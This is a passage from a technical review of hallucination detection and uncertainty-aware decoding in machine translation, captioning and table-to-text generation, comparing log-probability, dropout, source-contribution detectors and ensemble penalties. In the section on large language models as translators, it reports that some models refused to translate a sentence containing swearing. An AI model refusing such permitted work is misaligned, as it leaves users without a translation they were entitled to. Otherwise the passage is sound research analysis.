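| 0.83–0.89 | 78.9% | 87.3% | 31.5 | 35.2% | 16.9% |
| 0.04–0.27 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 72.8 | 22.2% | 7.7% |

The difference in faithfulness is very large, but fluency and BLEU change with it. More than half of the most uncertain sentences weren't fluent, which a reader can notice without seeing the table. For the most certain sentences, a BLEU score of 72.8 means the model came close to reproducing the reference, probably because many of these tables can be described with a stock sentence. Mean entropy may simply be separating easy tables from hard ones. A stricter test would compare only fluent sentences with one another, since a reader would miss a hallucination in those.

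The comparison also leaves out 85% of the sentences, including most of the borderline cases a detector would have to classify. Even in the middle group, about one sentence in five was unfaithful.

That group was also the most likely to include more of the table than the reference did. Xiao and Wang suggest that facts that references sometimes omit have higher entropy than facts they nearly always include. If so, a system that showed only its most certain sentences would lose some accurate detail along with the hallucinations.

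### Predicting the quality of a translation

Translation researchers had already asked whether a model's probabilities reveal how good its output is. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, translated Wikipedia sentences for six language pairs and had professional translators rate the results from 0 to 100. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with the ratings, on 1,000 sentences per pair. For the table below, the sign for entropy is reversed, so that a higher number is better in every column:

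| Language pair | Sequence log-probability | Mean entropy | Log-probability averaged over dropout runs | Similarity of dropout outputs | Trained estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala–English | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Nepali–English | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Estonian–English | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Romanian–English | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
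| English–German | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| English–Chinese | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The trained estimator is a separate neural network that learned from thousands of rated translations. Sequence log-probability needs no training and no extra computation, yet it does fairly well for four of the language pairs. Rescoring each translation in 30 dropout runs and averaging the scores improves the correlation for every pair.

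The figures for German are low partly because that system was so good. Half of its translations had ratings between 81 and 93, so there was little variation to predict. Detecting hallucinations is easier in one respect, because it only requires finding the very worst outputs, not ranking the good ones.

Fomicheva and colleagues also found a real case of the averaging problem. Two translations from Estonian had sequence log-probabilities of −0.50 and −0.48, but the translators rated one 62 and the other 1. In the bad translation, common function words had very high probabilities and content words had low ones, so the average hid the difference.

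Dropout outputs can expose such a failure when the model has captured little of the source's meaning. The model translated an Estonian sentence about people fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri". With dropout, one of its outputs was "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin". For a sentence it translated well, the dropout outputs differed only in details, such as "split" versus "gap".

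Dropout also made the score more sensitive to unfamiliar text. Without dropout, the average sequence log-probability of Estonian translations was −0.440 on familiar text and −0.445 on the Wikipedia sentences least like the training data, a negligible difference. Averaged over dropout runs, the figures were −0.592 and −0.685.

Training and decoding, as well as the quality of the system, affect how informative the probabilities are. When Fomicheva and colleagues trained the Estonian model for longer, its translations stopped improving but the correlation between probability and quality got worse. Their explanation is that a model that already predicts most of its training examples correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. Compared with beam search, sampling lowered the average rating from 59 to 42 but raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.53. An ensemble of four models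 improved both.

### Finding hallucinations among 1.3 million translations

Quality ratings use a single scale for hallucinations and clumsy grammar, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues looked for hallucinations specifically. They trained a 77-million-parameter German-to-English model on two thirds of a dataset of 5.8 million sentence pairs and translated the remaining third. Removing badly matched pairs from that third left about 1.3 million.

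Many earlier studies made hallucinations more frequent by adding noise to the data or using unfamiliar text. Guerreiro and colleagues did neither, so their data contained very few. Previous studies of familiar text reported rates of 0.2% to 2%. At 0.2%, a random sample of 3,415 translations would contain about seven hallucinations.

They used ten detection methods to pick likely candidates instead:

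- COMET, a neural quality score, and CHRF2, which counts shared character sequences, both compare the output with a reference translation. A live system has no reference, so these mainly show what is achievable.
- COMET-QE is a version of COMET that needs no reference.
- Two simple rules look for repeated phrases and for identical translations of different sources.
- Two methods examine attention, the weight the model gives to each source token as it writes.
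- A separately trained model looks for replaced words.
- Two methods measure uncertainty. One is sequence log-probability, and the other is how much the translation differs from ten produced with dropout.

Each method contributed up to 250 of its worst-scoring translations and a further sample of 250 from its worst 0.4% (about 5,000 translations). After duplicates were removed, professional translators labelled the remaining 3,415. Although all of these had scored poorly on at least one method, 60% were correct, while 1,073 contained lesser errors and 294 were hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached from the source, 90 were strongly detached, and 86 were oscillatory.

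#### The simplest score did best

Sequence log-probability was the best detector that works without a reference, and it did about as well as COMET with a reference. It flagged most of the hallucinations that the better attention method and the dropout comparison found. The dropout comparison also did fairly well, so most hallucinations changed when random parts of the model were turned off.

The more specialised methods were disappointing. The rule for repeated phrases never wrongly flagged a translation, but it found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. The rule for repeated translations found only 7 of the 118 fully detached hallucinations. COMET-QE identified lesser errors well but missed nearly all the fully detached hallucinations. Using it as a second filter would have discarded almost 80% of the hallucinations that sequence log-probability had found.

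Results varied with the kind of hallucination, as expected from averaging over a sentence. Fully detached outputs were the easiest to detect. Strongly detached ones were harder, and their labels were less certain because the translators agreed on them only moderately. COMET and COMET-QE tied for best on oscillatory outputs. Repetition may make these outputs harder to detect with a probability score, because a phrase that has already appeared twice is easy to predict a third time.

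#### Recall within a pool of suspects

A hallucination could enter the pool only if at least one of the ten methods ranked it among the worst 0.4% of translations. The results therefore show how many of the pool's 294 hallucinations each method caught. Nobody knows how many hallucinations the full 1.3 million translations contained, so the share each method would catch is also unknown.

This matters most for confident errors, because a hallucination with a high log-probability could enter the pool only if a different method flagged it. COMET, which uses the reference, presumably caught some of these, but the pool probably still contains too few. Sequence log-probability would then appear to catch a larger share of hallucinations than it does.

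Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, reused the pool and calculated how precise each detector would be if it had to catch 90% of the hallucinations. They count 323 hallucinations, having evidently moved 29 of the lesser errors into that category. They also tried two detectors that relate the output to its source. ALTI+ works inside the translation model and estimates how much each output token depends on the source sentence as opposed to the words already written. LaBSE is a separate model that converts sentences in many languages into vectors, so that sentences with similar meanings end up close together. All figures are percentages:

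| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall | AUROC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| LaBSE similarity | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |
| COMET, with the reference | 83.4 | 19.2 | 87.7 | 12.6 |

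Sequence log-probability has poor precision despite its AUROC of 83. To catch 90% of the hallucinations, it would have to flag about 2,100 of the 3,415 translations, and six out of seven flags would be false alarms. The task is unusually hard on this pool because its correct translations were selected for looking suspicious. In ordinary traffic, most correct translations would be easier to tell from hallucinations, but hallucinations would also be much rarer.

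Checking how much the model used the source, with ALTI+, more than doubled the precision for fully detached hallucinations. The advantage disappeared when Dale and colleagues included the other kinds of hallucination. They suggest this is because ALTI+ also averages over the output, so it works best when most of the tokens are hallucinated.

### Translating the flagged sentences again

If most hallucinations are unstable, running the model again may produce a correct translation. Guerreiro and colleagues built a repair method, DeHallucinator, on this idea. The system first uses sequence log-probability to flag a suspicious translation. The model then translates the sentence ten more times with dropout, and the system keeps the candidate that COMET-QE scores highest.

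They tried it on 200 flagged translations and had the results relabelled. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third of its earlier level. Nearly all the translations that were already correct stayed correct, which is important because a third of the flagged ones were false alarms.

COMET-QE surprisingly helps here, even though it detected hallucinations badly. But choosing the best of ten candidates is a different task, and several of the ten are usually good. Sequence log-probability also worked for choosing, but slightly less well. Dale and colleagues later found that source contribution chose about as well as COMET-QE, so the whole repair can run on the translation model alone.

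Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations come from bad luck during generation rather than a deep defect in the model. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. The 118 examples contained only 44 different sentences, and the one about friendly and helpful staff also appeared as the translation of a sentence about mobile phones. Only four of the 44 exactly copied a training reference, but the sentences contained long stretches of text that occurred often in training. A model that has learned a sentence this thoroughly will presumably still produce it with some of its units switched off.

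Even so, the second attempt got the meaning of the sentence about mobile phones right, apart from an odd reference to "dustproofing". The method's larger limitation is that it only retranslates what the detector flags, so a hallucination with a high log-probability still reaches the user.

### Checking how the model uses the source

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, got much worse results from probability. They tested a German–English model on European Union legislation and an English–Chinese model on TED talks, both unlike the text the models were trained on. The models' probability had an AUROC of 37.7 on the legislation, worse than guessing, and 49.8 on the talks.

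On inspection, faithful translations sometimes had low probabilities because they contained rare words, and hallucinations sometimes had high probabilities because they consisted mostly of common words. Legislation contains many unusual terms, so a correct translation of it may well have a lower probability than a fluent sentence unrelated to the source.

The choice of examples probably also contributed to the difference from Guerreiro's results. Xu and colleagues picked most of their candidates for low BLEU, low COMET or low similarity between source and translation. They did not use low probability as a criterion, so confident hallucinations were more likely to be included. Both results can be right, because neither collection is a random sample of a system's output, and a score that works on familiar text may fail on unfamiliar text.

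Xu and colleagues' own detector is based on how the model uses the source. Layerwise relevance propagation works backwards through the network from each output token to estimate how much each source token and earlier output token contributed to it. To learn which patterns of contribution accompany hallucination, Xu and colleagues induced it by misspelling words, capitalising some at random or inserting a stray token at the start, and kept the cases in which the translation changed completely.

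In these hallucinations, the source contributed slightly more than usual, although one might expect a hallucinating model to rely on it less. In a normal translation, the model draws on different source words as it moves through the sentence. When it hallucinated, it relied on the same few source tokens throughout, often ones near the beginning of the source.

Xu and colleagues trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters to recognise these patterns. Its AUROC on natural hallucinations was 91.4 for the German–English model and 96.5 for the English–Chinese one. A much larger classifier, given the source and translation as text, scored 93.3 on English–Chinese but only 45.6 on the German legislation. Removing the measure of how static the pattern was lowered the small classifier's AUROC by about 15 points.

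In a more realistic test on 10,000 ordinary news sentences, where hallucinations are rare, 9 of the 20 translations that the small classifier ranked as most suspicious were hallucinations. The classifier can miss a detached output caused by a long run of words that were rare in the model's training data, since the model may still move through the source normally.

### Eighteen translation directions

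These studies cover German–English and English–Chinese. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 18 directions, using a small version of NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages. The directions include widely used languages such as Arabic and Russian, and three languages with little training data: Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. The dataset is small for the number of directions it covers. *OTTAWA* (2024), a later study of detection by aligning words, reports 2,865 examples in total, with 145 to 197 per direction.

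HalOmi defines hallucination more broadly than Guerreiro does. It counts a word as hallucinated if nothing in the source corresponds to it, so a translation with one or two invented words is a mild hallucination, and a detector should rank it as less severe than a fully invented translation.

Several earlier improvements did not carry over to this wider test. Averaged over the translation directions, sequence log-probability was more reliable than ALTI+ or LaBSE, although both had looked better on German–English alone. The attention-based detector from *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) had also done well on German–English, but here it performed close to chance. Most external models did badly on the languages with little data, presumably because their training included too little text in those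 languages. The exception was BLASER 2.0-QE, which predicts how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are. It matched the best methods on the well-resourced languages and beat them on the others. The best scores, on a scale equivalent to AUROC, were 0.89 on the well-resourced languages and 0.79 on the others.

Some English-to-Spanish examples show what the average misses:

| Translation | Sequence log-probability | Label |
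|---|---|---|
| "Speaker of the House" rendered with "de Representantes" (of Representatives) added | −0.39 | Hallucination |
| A long sentence in which "big guys" became the non-word "cygranos" | −0.72 | Hallucination |
| A correct sentence about the entertainer Larry Grayson | −0.74 | Correct |
| "Bye," rendered as "Hasta luego, amigo" | −2.58 | Hallucination |
| "Kemet." left as "Kemet." | −2.76 | Correct |

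The correct one-word translation has the lowest score because it is a rare name, with no easy tokens to raise the average. The two hallucinations in long sentences score higher than a correct translation. The addition about the House of Representatives is true and harmless, but an equally fluent false addition could score just as high.

Dale and colleagues found that source contribution worked better than log-probability for individual words, the reverse of the result for sentences. Combining the two worked better still. They also tried subtracting the log-probability a word would have with an empty source, so that merely fitting the surrounding English or Spanish adds little to a word's score. For well-resourced languages, this worked better than the ordinary log-probability.

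Weak signals from the source text may be a particular problem in languages with little data. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, argue that a Sinhala-to-English model can write probable English while largely ignoring the Sinhala. They trained a detector on translations they had deliberately corrupted and applied it to eight translation systems. Log-probability correlated only weakly to moderately with the share of words the detector flagged, from −0.10 to −0.44. The correlation may be weak partly because they summed log-probabilities instead of averaging them, which makes the scores depend on length, and partly because the detector makes mistakes.

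The sentence-level detector worked best in tuning when it flagged any sentence containing at least one suspicious token. Every rule that required a larger share did worse, as one would expect if a single wrong name or number is enough to make a sentence unfaithful.

### Large language models as translators

Most of these experiments use models that only translate. General-purpose language models now translate too, and the text they add looks different. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe outputs they encountered at Language Weaver, a commercial translation company. Some outputs still repeat a word endlessly. Others contain a remark such as "Certainly!" before the translation, an explanation of the wording, or a refusal to translate a sentence with swearing in it.

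The hardest cases to detect are additions of a word or two. An English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became a Dutch sentence about North Korea's program, although the source never names the country. North Korea is an easy guess from the context, so a model may well give the addition a high probability. Even a low probability for so few words will barely change the sentence's average.

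Vasileva and Sim also found LaBSE inadequate for such small additions, although it had been one of the best detectors for older systems. One alternative they tried aligns the words of the translation with those of the source and flags any run of two or three translated words that match nothing in the source. It can't catch a single added word, because correct translations often need an extra word and flagging each one would raise too many false alarms. In a sample of 197 English-to-Italian translations, 22 contained additions, too few to measure any detector precisely.

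When several wordings are correct, they share the probability, so each gets less. Other recent work tries to correct for this. The method in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (2025) raises the score where a few tokens dominate the distribution, which increased the score's correlation with quality by an average of 0.208 across several tasks and models. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) addresses the same underconfidence. A correction that depends only on the shape of the distribution should reduce false alarms about wording, but it may also hide some real confusion about the source.

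Researchers also use evidence other than token probabilities. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses BLASER 2.0-QE to find a language model's hallucinated translations, then trains the model to avoid them. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) asks language models how confident they are in each word of a translation.

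Few studies have directly tested sequence log-probability on hallucinations by language models, so its success with the older systems may not carry over. It worked best on sentences that were entirely detached from their source, which are nearly the opposite of the small, plausible additions that Vasileva and Sim describe.

### Reading the scores in order

Averaging also discards the order of the token scores, which *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps. At each position, HALT takes the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens, including the one chosen, and adds five derived quantities, such as the entropy among the alternatives. A small recurrent network with 5 million parameters reads this sequence in both directions and bases its prediction on the 15% of positions where its internal response is strongest. In a 20-token sentence that is three positions, so one improbable word can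 still affect the result.

Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labelled texts and tested it on ten kinds of task, including summarization, data-to-text and reasoning but not translation. They measured macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognizing hallucinated and correct texts. HALT scored 0.67, while the best classifier that used only summary statistics of the same log-probabilities scored 0.43. HALT still scored 0.59 with one log-probability at each position instead of 20, so keeping the log-probabilities in sequence rather than summarizing them accounted for much of the gain.

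The size of that gain depends on the measure. Macro-F1, unlike AUROC, requires a fixed threshold, and with one threshold for all ten tasks, several of the simple scores put nearly every text in the same category. On RAGTruth, the collection of texts written from documents and data, HALT had an AUROC of 70.7, compared with 63.0 for perplexity, which ranks texts exactly as sequence log-probability does. A trained detector that takes the text and its source as input reached 82.6.

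In most of these tests, the log-probabilities came from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that hadn't written the texts, so they measured how improbable a text was according to Llama rather than how uncertain its author had been. When Llama had written the texts itself, the results were mixed. HALT had an AUROC of 0.90 on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, and beat a method that samples 20 further answers and checks whether they agree. On news summaries from XSUM, HALT scored only 0.59, while the sampling method scored 0.68.

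HALT also has to be trained separately for each language model. When Shapiro and colleagues gave the version trained on Llama's log-probabilities those of Qwen 2.5, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to the 0.51 expected from random guessing. Language models evidently differ in how their uncertainty rises and falls around a hallucination, so a pattern learned from one is of little use for another.

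## Uncertainty-aware beam search

A detector can flag a hallucination only once the model has written it. Xiao and Wang also tried to prevent hallucinations during writing, by changing how beam search ranks its partial outputs, or prefixes. Ordinary beam search keeps the prefixes with the highest log-probability. Uncertainty-aware beam search first subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{score}(y) = \ln p(y \mid x) - \lambda \, u(y \mid x)$$

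Here $u(y \mid x)$ is the accumulated uncertainty of the prefix $y$, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer chooses. A weight of zero gives ordinary beam search. The penalty can use total uncertainty, only its aleatoric part, or only its epistemic part, and Xiao and Wang compared all three.

With a deep ensemble, one step of decoding works as follows:

1. Every model in the ensemble predicts the next token for each prefix in the beam.
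2. For each prefix, the decoder averages the predictions and calculates the chosen kind of uncertainty.
3. The decoder extends each prefix by every token in the vocabulary. It adds the token's log-probability to the prefix's log-probability, and the uncertainty at this position to the prefix's uncertainty.
4. It scores all the extensions with the formula above and keeps the best few as the new beam.

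Suppose prefix A has a log-probability of −2.0 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.05 nats, while prefix B has −2.6 and 0.01. Ordinary beam search prefers A, which is 1.8 times as probable. The penalty gives B an advantage of $0.04\lambda$, which exceeds the 0.6 gap in log-probability when $\lambda$ is above 15. At $\lambda = 10$, A still scores higher (−2.5 against −2.7), but at $\lambda = 20$, B does (−2.8 against −3.0).

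The weight $\lambda$ sets how much probability the decoder trades for lower uncertainty. At $\lambda = 80$, a prefix with 0.01 nats more uncertainty than another must be 2.2 times as probable to get the same score.

### Avoiding a position rather than choosing a better word

Xiao and Wang leave the exact form of $u$ open, but they describe the method as limiting the total uncertainty of the text, which suggests a sum over positions. Writing $u(c_i)$ for the uncertainty at step $i$, the score of a prefix of $t$ tokens is then

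$$\text{score}(y_1, \dots, y_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \big[ \ln p(y_i \mid c_i) - \lambda \, u(c_i) \big]$$

The context $c_i$ ends just before the token $y_i$, so all continuations of one prefix receive the same penalty. For example, a prefix for the photograph of a man with a bicycle might be "a man standing next to a red". If the models' predictions differ on whether "bicycle" or "motorcycle" comes next, the penalty lowers the scores of both continuations equally, and the more probable one still ranks higher. The penalty can change the ranking only by moving a different prefix, such as "a man standing outside", ahead of both, if the models' predictions for its next word differ less.

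The method therefore reorders prefixes, but not the words that could follow a given prefix. It has no effect on greedy search, which keeps only one prefix at a time. It would not affect random sampling either, because subtracting the same amount from every log-probability multiplies every probability by the same factor, which cancels when the decoder rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

A word can still affect later penalties, because it becomes part of the context for the next prediction. If writing "motorcycle" made the models' predictions for the rest of the caption diverge, that prefix would fall in the ranking over the following steps. But Snel and Oh found that uncertainty barely distinguishes the later tokens of a hallucinated passage from ordinary text, so a wrong word may lead to no more later penalty than a right one.

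The better prefix also has to be in the beam already. If every prefix in the beam leads to the same uncertain position, the decoder has nothing to switch to. A wider beam would hold more alternatives, but Meister and colleagues note that widening it beyond five can make the text worse.

Raw log-probability already favours short outputs, and summing an uncertainty penalty over the tokens strengthens that bias, since uncertainty is never negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending the caption after "a vase filled with flowers" has a log-probability of −3.0, while continuing with "sitting on top of a table" and then ending has −1.5. Ordinary beam search scores the longer caption 1.5 higher. If epistemic uncertainty averages 0.02 nats at each of the six extra positions, the longer caption accumulates an extra 0.12, so the shorter caption scores higher at any penalty weight above 12.5.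 The table is then dropped whether or not it is in the photograph.

One remedy is to add a fixed reward for every token. Meister and colleagues treat length rewards and other adjustments as cases of log-probability minus a weighted penalty, a form that also covers uncertainty-aware beam search. With a reward of 0.4 per token and $\lambda = 20$, the combined adjustment would lower the score only at positions with more than 0.02 nats of uncertainty. However, Meister and colleagues regard such rewards as a patch because text quality still declines with wide beams.

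### Results on captions

Xiao and Wang tested the method on their four captioning architectures, with an ensemble of five models for each. They tried weights from 10 to 80 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.1 to 4 for aleatoric and total uncertainty, because epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty differ in size. They plotted CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, against CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated.

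For all four architectures, larger weights on the uncertainty penalty reduced both hallucination and CIDEr scores. Penalising epistemic uncertainty gave the best trade-off, with higher CIDEr scores than penalising aleatoric or total uncertainty.

Xiao and Wang give more detail for BUTD. Multiplying the number of objects by the hallucinated share gives approximate counts of unsupported and supported mentions:

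| Penalty | Weight | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | Unsupported mentions | Supported mentions | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7,328 | 5.5% | 403 | 6,925 | 0% |
| Epistemic | 10 | 7,195 | 5.2% | 374 | 6,821 | 0% |
| Epistemic | 20 | 7,078 | 4.9% | 347 | 6,731 | 0.2% |
| Epistemic | 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 290 | 6,622 | 1.5% |
| Epistemic | 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 234 | 6,259 | 4.6% |
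| Aleatoric | 0.4 | 7,051 | 5.1% | 360 | 6,691 | 0% |
| Aleatoric | 1.0 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 320 | 6,480 | 1.0% |
| Aleatoric | 4.0 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 178 | 4,171 | 28.4% |

With an epistemic weight of 80, the captions contain about 169 fewer hallucinated object mentions and 666 fewer correct ones, so the method removes roughly four correct mentions for every hallucinated one. Random deletion would remove 17, so the penalty is selective but not very precise.

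The fall from 5.5% to 3.6% is too large to be sampling error. With this many objects, the standard error of the difference is about 0.35 percentage points, so a drop of 1.9 points is clear even if errors in the same caption tend to occur together. However, these figures come from one ensemble of one architecture, and a second set of training runs might give somewhat different ones.

At a weight of 80, the average caption length falls only from 9.31 words to 9.12, while the number of objects falls by 11%. The vase photograph shows how a caption can lose objects without getting much shorter. At a weight of 20, the caption becomes "a vase filled with lots of white flowers", which drops the non-existent table and correctly adds a colour. At 80, it becomes "there is a vase that has flowers in it", which is also faithful but padded with easily predicted words. Such words add little to the accumulated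 uncertainty, so a wordy caption with few details can still score well.

In another example, the caption "a wooden cutting board topped with lots of food" stays the same at a weight of 20 but becomes "a cutting board that has a bunch on it" at 80. The new caption no longer mentions food and barely makes sense, but CHAIR does not measure fluency.

#### Why penalising aleatoric uncertainty goes wrong

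An epistemic penalty weight of 40 and an aleatoric penalty weight of 4 give nearly the same hallucination rate, 4.2% and 4.1% respectively. But captions generated with the epistemic penalty mention 6,912 objects, while those generated with the aleatoric penalty mention 4,349. Much of the difference comes from stock sentences such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for", which make up 28.4% of the captions under the aleatoric penalty.

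If the photographs given stock sentences would otherwise have had captions with an average number of objects, those sentences account for about 2,080 of the 2,979 lost mentions, so the other captions must have lost objects too.

Xiao and Wang hypothesise that the difference arises because penalising epistemic uncertainty steers the decoder towards text on which the model is well calibrated, while penalising aleatoric uncertainty favours low entropy everywhere, even where the data are varied.

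The stock sentence fits this account because the words after "there is no image" are presumably almost certain, so the sentence accumulates little aleatoric uncertainty. An ordinary caption has many positions where several words would be correct, such as "bike" and "bicycle", and an aleatoric penalty lowers its score at each one. An epistemic penalty avoids this if the five models divide their probability between the correct words in the same way.

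But agreement among the models does not guarantee calibration, and the epistemic penalty has no effect on an error that all five make with equal confidence.

The stock sentence is also false, since there is an image. The sentence mentions no objects, so CHAIR counts no hallucination in it, and the rate of 4.1% makes the aleatoric penalty look much better than it is. The same problem affects the epistemic penalty at a weight of 80, where 4.6% of the captions are generic.

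CHAIR can also wrongly flag objects that are in the image. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, manually checked the objects CHAIR flagged in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 500 photographs. More than 55% of the flags were unjustified. Human captions often leave out objects such as a laptop's keyboard or the table things stand on, so CHAIR counts a model's mention of them as a hallucination.

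This error rate is probably lower for BUTD's short captions, because Feng and colleagues found that the problem gets worse as captions become more detailed. But some of the 169 unsupported mentions that the penalty removed may have been correct, and mentions of background tables are among the most likely to have been.

### Results on table descriptions

For the ToTTo tables, Xiao and Wang again used five models and penalised only epistemic uncertainty. They drew a random sample of 100 sentences for each weight and had people rate them:

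| Weight | Faithful | Fluent | BLEU | Less informative than the reference | More informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 92% | 40.1 | 34% | 6% |
| 10 | 84% | 83% | 33.6 | 41% | 8% |
| 20 | 80% | 73% | 27.4 | 52% | 6% |

Xiao and Wang read the rise from 79% to 84% as a reduction in hallucination, but 100 sentences per weight are too few to show this. Treating the samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is

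$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{100} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{100}} \approx 0.055$$

or 5.5 percentage points, slightly more than the gain itself. A 95% interval runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. If the true gain were 5 points, an experimenter would need about 940 ratings per weight to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Rating the same tables at every weight could reduce that number.

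The drawbacks are easier to establish. As the weight increases from 0 to 20, fluency drops by 19 points (standard error about 5), and the share of sentences that contain less information than the reference rises by 18 points (standard error about 7). Faithfulness is the same at both weights, even though sentences with fewer claims have fewer chances to be wrong.

The outputs show the decoder avoiding uncertain positions, as expected from the formula. Without a penalty, the model wrote that Janet Gaynor won the Academy Award for best actress "for his performance in janet gaynor", where the reference names the film *7th Heaven*. At a penalty weight of 10, the model ended the sentence after the award, which removed the error but left out the film.

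A penalty weight of 20 removed correct information from a sentence about the athlete Thomas Barrows. The reference and the unpenalised sentence both mention the Virgin Islands and the 2008 Summer Olympics, but the penalised sentence says only that Barrows received a total score of 164.

### When saying less is worthwhile

These examples support the criticism that the method mainly makes the text less informative. On ToTTo, the outputs lose information without reliably becoming more faithful. For captions, the criticism is only partly right, because the objects the method removes are hallucinated more often than those it keeps.

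With an epistemic weight of 40, BUTD's captions lose about 2.7 supported object mentions for each unsupported one removed. This trade-off is worthwhile if mentioning an absent object does more harm than omitting two or three present ones. That could be true of captions for blind users, who cannot check them against the photograph.

Raising the weight from 40 to 80 is a worse trade-off, losing 6.4 supported mentions for each further hallucination avoided. An aleatoric weight of 4 loses about 12 per hallucination avoided overall, before counting the false claim in the stock sentences.

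The unpenalised captions may also have mentioned too many objects. The human captions in the comparison average 10.44 words and mention 6,114 objects, while BUTD's unpenalised captions are shorter but mention 7,328. Even at an epistemic weight of 80, BUTD mentions more objects than people do, so the drop in objects does not necessarily make its captions less complete than human ones. The lower CIDEr scores suggest that the penalised captions resemble human captions less in other respects.

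Feng and colleagues question whether accuracy requires brevity. In one description, LLaVA-1.5 counted five people, but it counted four when the researchers hid the first sentence from it. They therefore generate several short statements about an image in parallel, so that none depends on another. Their beam search adds a reward for statements that differ from one another, and the model then combines some of them into a description. On a collection of densely annotated photographs, they report more detailed descriptions with little hallucination, although they measured both with their own metrics.

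### Cost and tuning

The cost of training and running five models was affordable for the captioners of 2021, but not for most developers of large language models.

Recent methods avoid training several complete models. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) keeps one large model fixed and gives each ensemble member its own low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights. It runs all the adapters in a single pass and calculates their token-level disagreement with the same entropy formula as a deep ensemble.

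*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) removes the extra training. It adds small random changes to the attention layers of an existing model and treats each changed version as an ensemble member. The original model writes the text, and the changed versions are used only to measure uncertainty. On three sets of mathematics problems, summed epistemic uncertainty identified wrong solutions better than standard confidence measures did, and using it to guide generation improved accuracy. These problems have no source document, so the experiments don't show whether the method improves faithfulness.

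A different method of estimating uncertainty will usually need a different weight. Random changes to one model may produce much less disagreement than five separate training runs, and then a weight of 20 would have less effect. The right weight also depends on the task. A weight of 80 leaves most captions usable, but 20 already damages many table descriptions, perhaps because the models disagree most on their names and numbers.

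Developers therefore have to tune the uncertainty penalty's weight for each system. This is easy for image captioning because CHAIR measures hallucination automatically. For table-to-text generation, they would need hundreds of human ratings per candidate weight to detect a gain as small as the one Xiao and Wang reported.

### One weak replication

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination In Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, re-implemented uncertainty-aware beam search for a different task. Their models received a conversation and a short text containing relevant facts, and had to write a reply that the text supported. A trained classifier then judged which replies were faithful. For a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, the results on three datasets were:

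| Dataset | Ordinary beam search | Uncertainty-aware beam search |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 66.0% | 65.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| TopicalChat | 12.1% | 13.2% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that controlling token-level uncertainty cannot effectively reduce hallucination in this task. But they set the weight on epistemic uncertainty to only 0.2, whereas Xiao and Wang used 10 to 80 in their published experiments. In the example of prefixes A and B, a weight of 0.2 closes 0.008 of the 0.6-nat gap. The decoder was therefore probably close to ordinary beam search, and the experiment is weak evidence about how the method performs at its intended strength.

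Their own method generates five complete replies and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability. Unlike the uncertainty penalty, this score can distinguish two replies that differ only in their last word. On FaithDial, the method raised the share of faithful replies from 66.0% to 73.9% with beam search, and from 91.2% to 97.6% with a form of random sampling. On the other two datasets, it slightly lowered the share with beam search.

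### Later relatives

Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, wrote that few methods actively consider uncertainty during text generation. They replace the penalty used in uncertainty-aware beam search with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates several candidates and returns the one most similar, on average, to all of them. They draw the candidates from several models, so a detail that only one model invents should receive little support from the other candidates.

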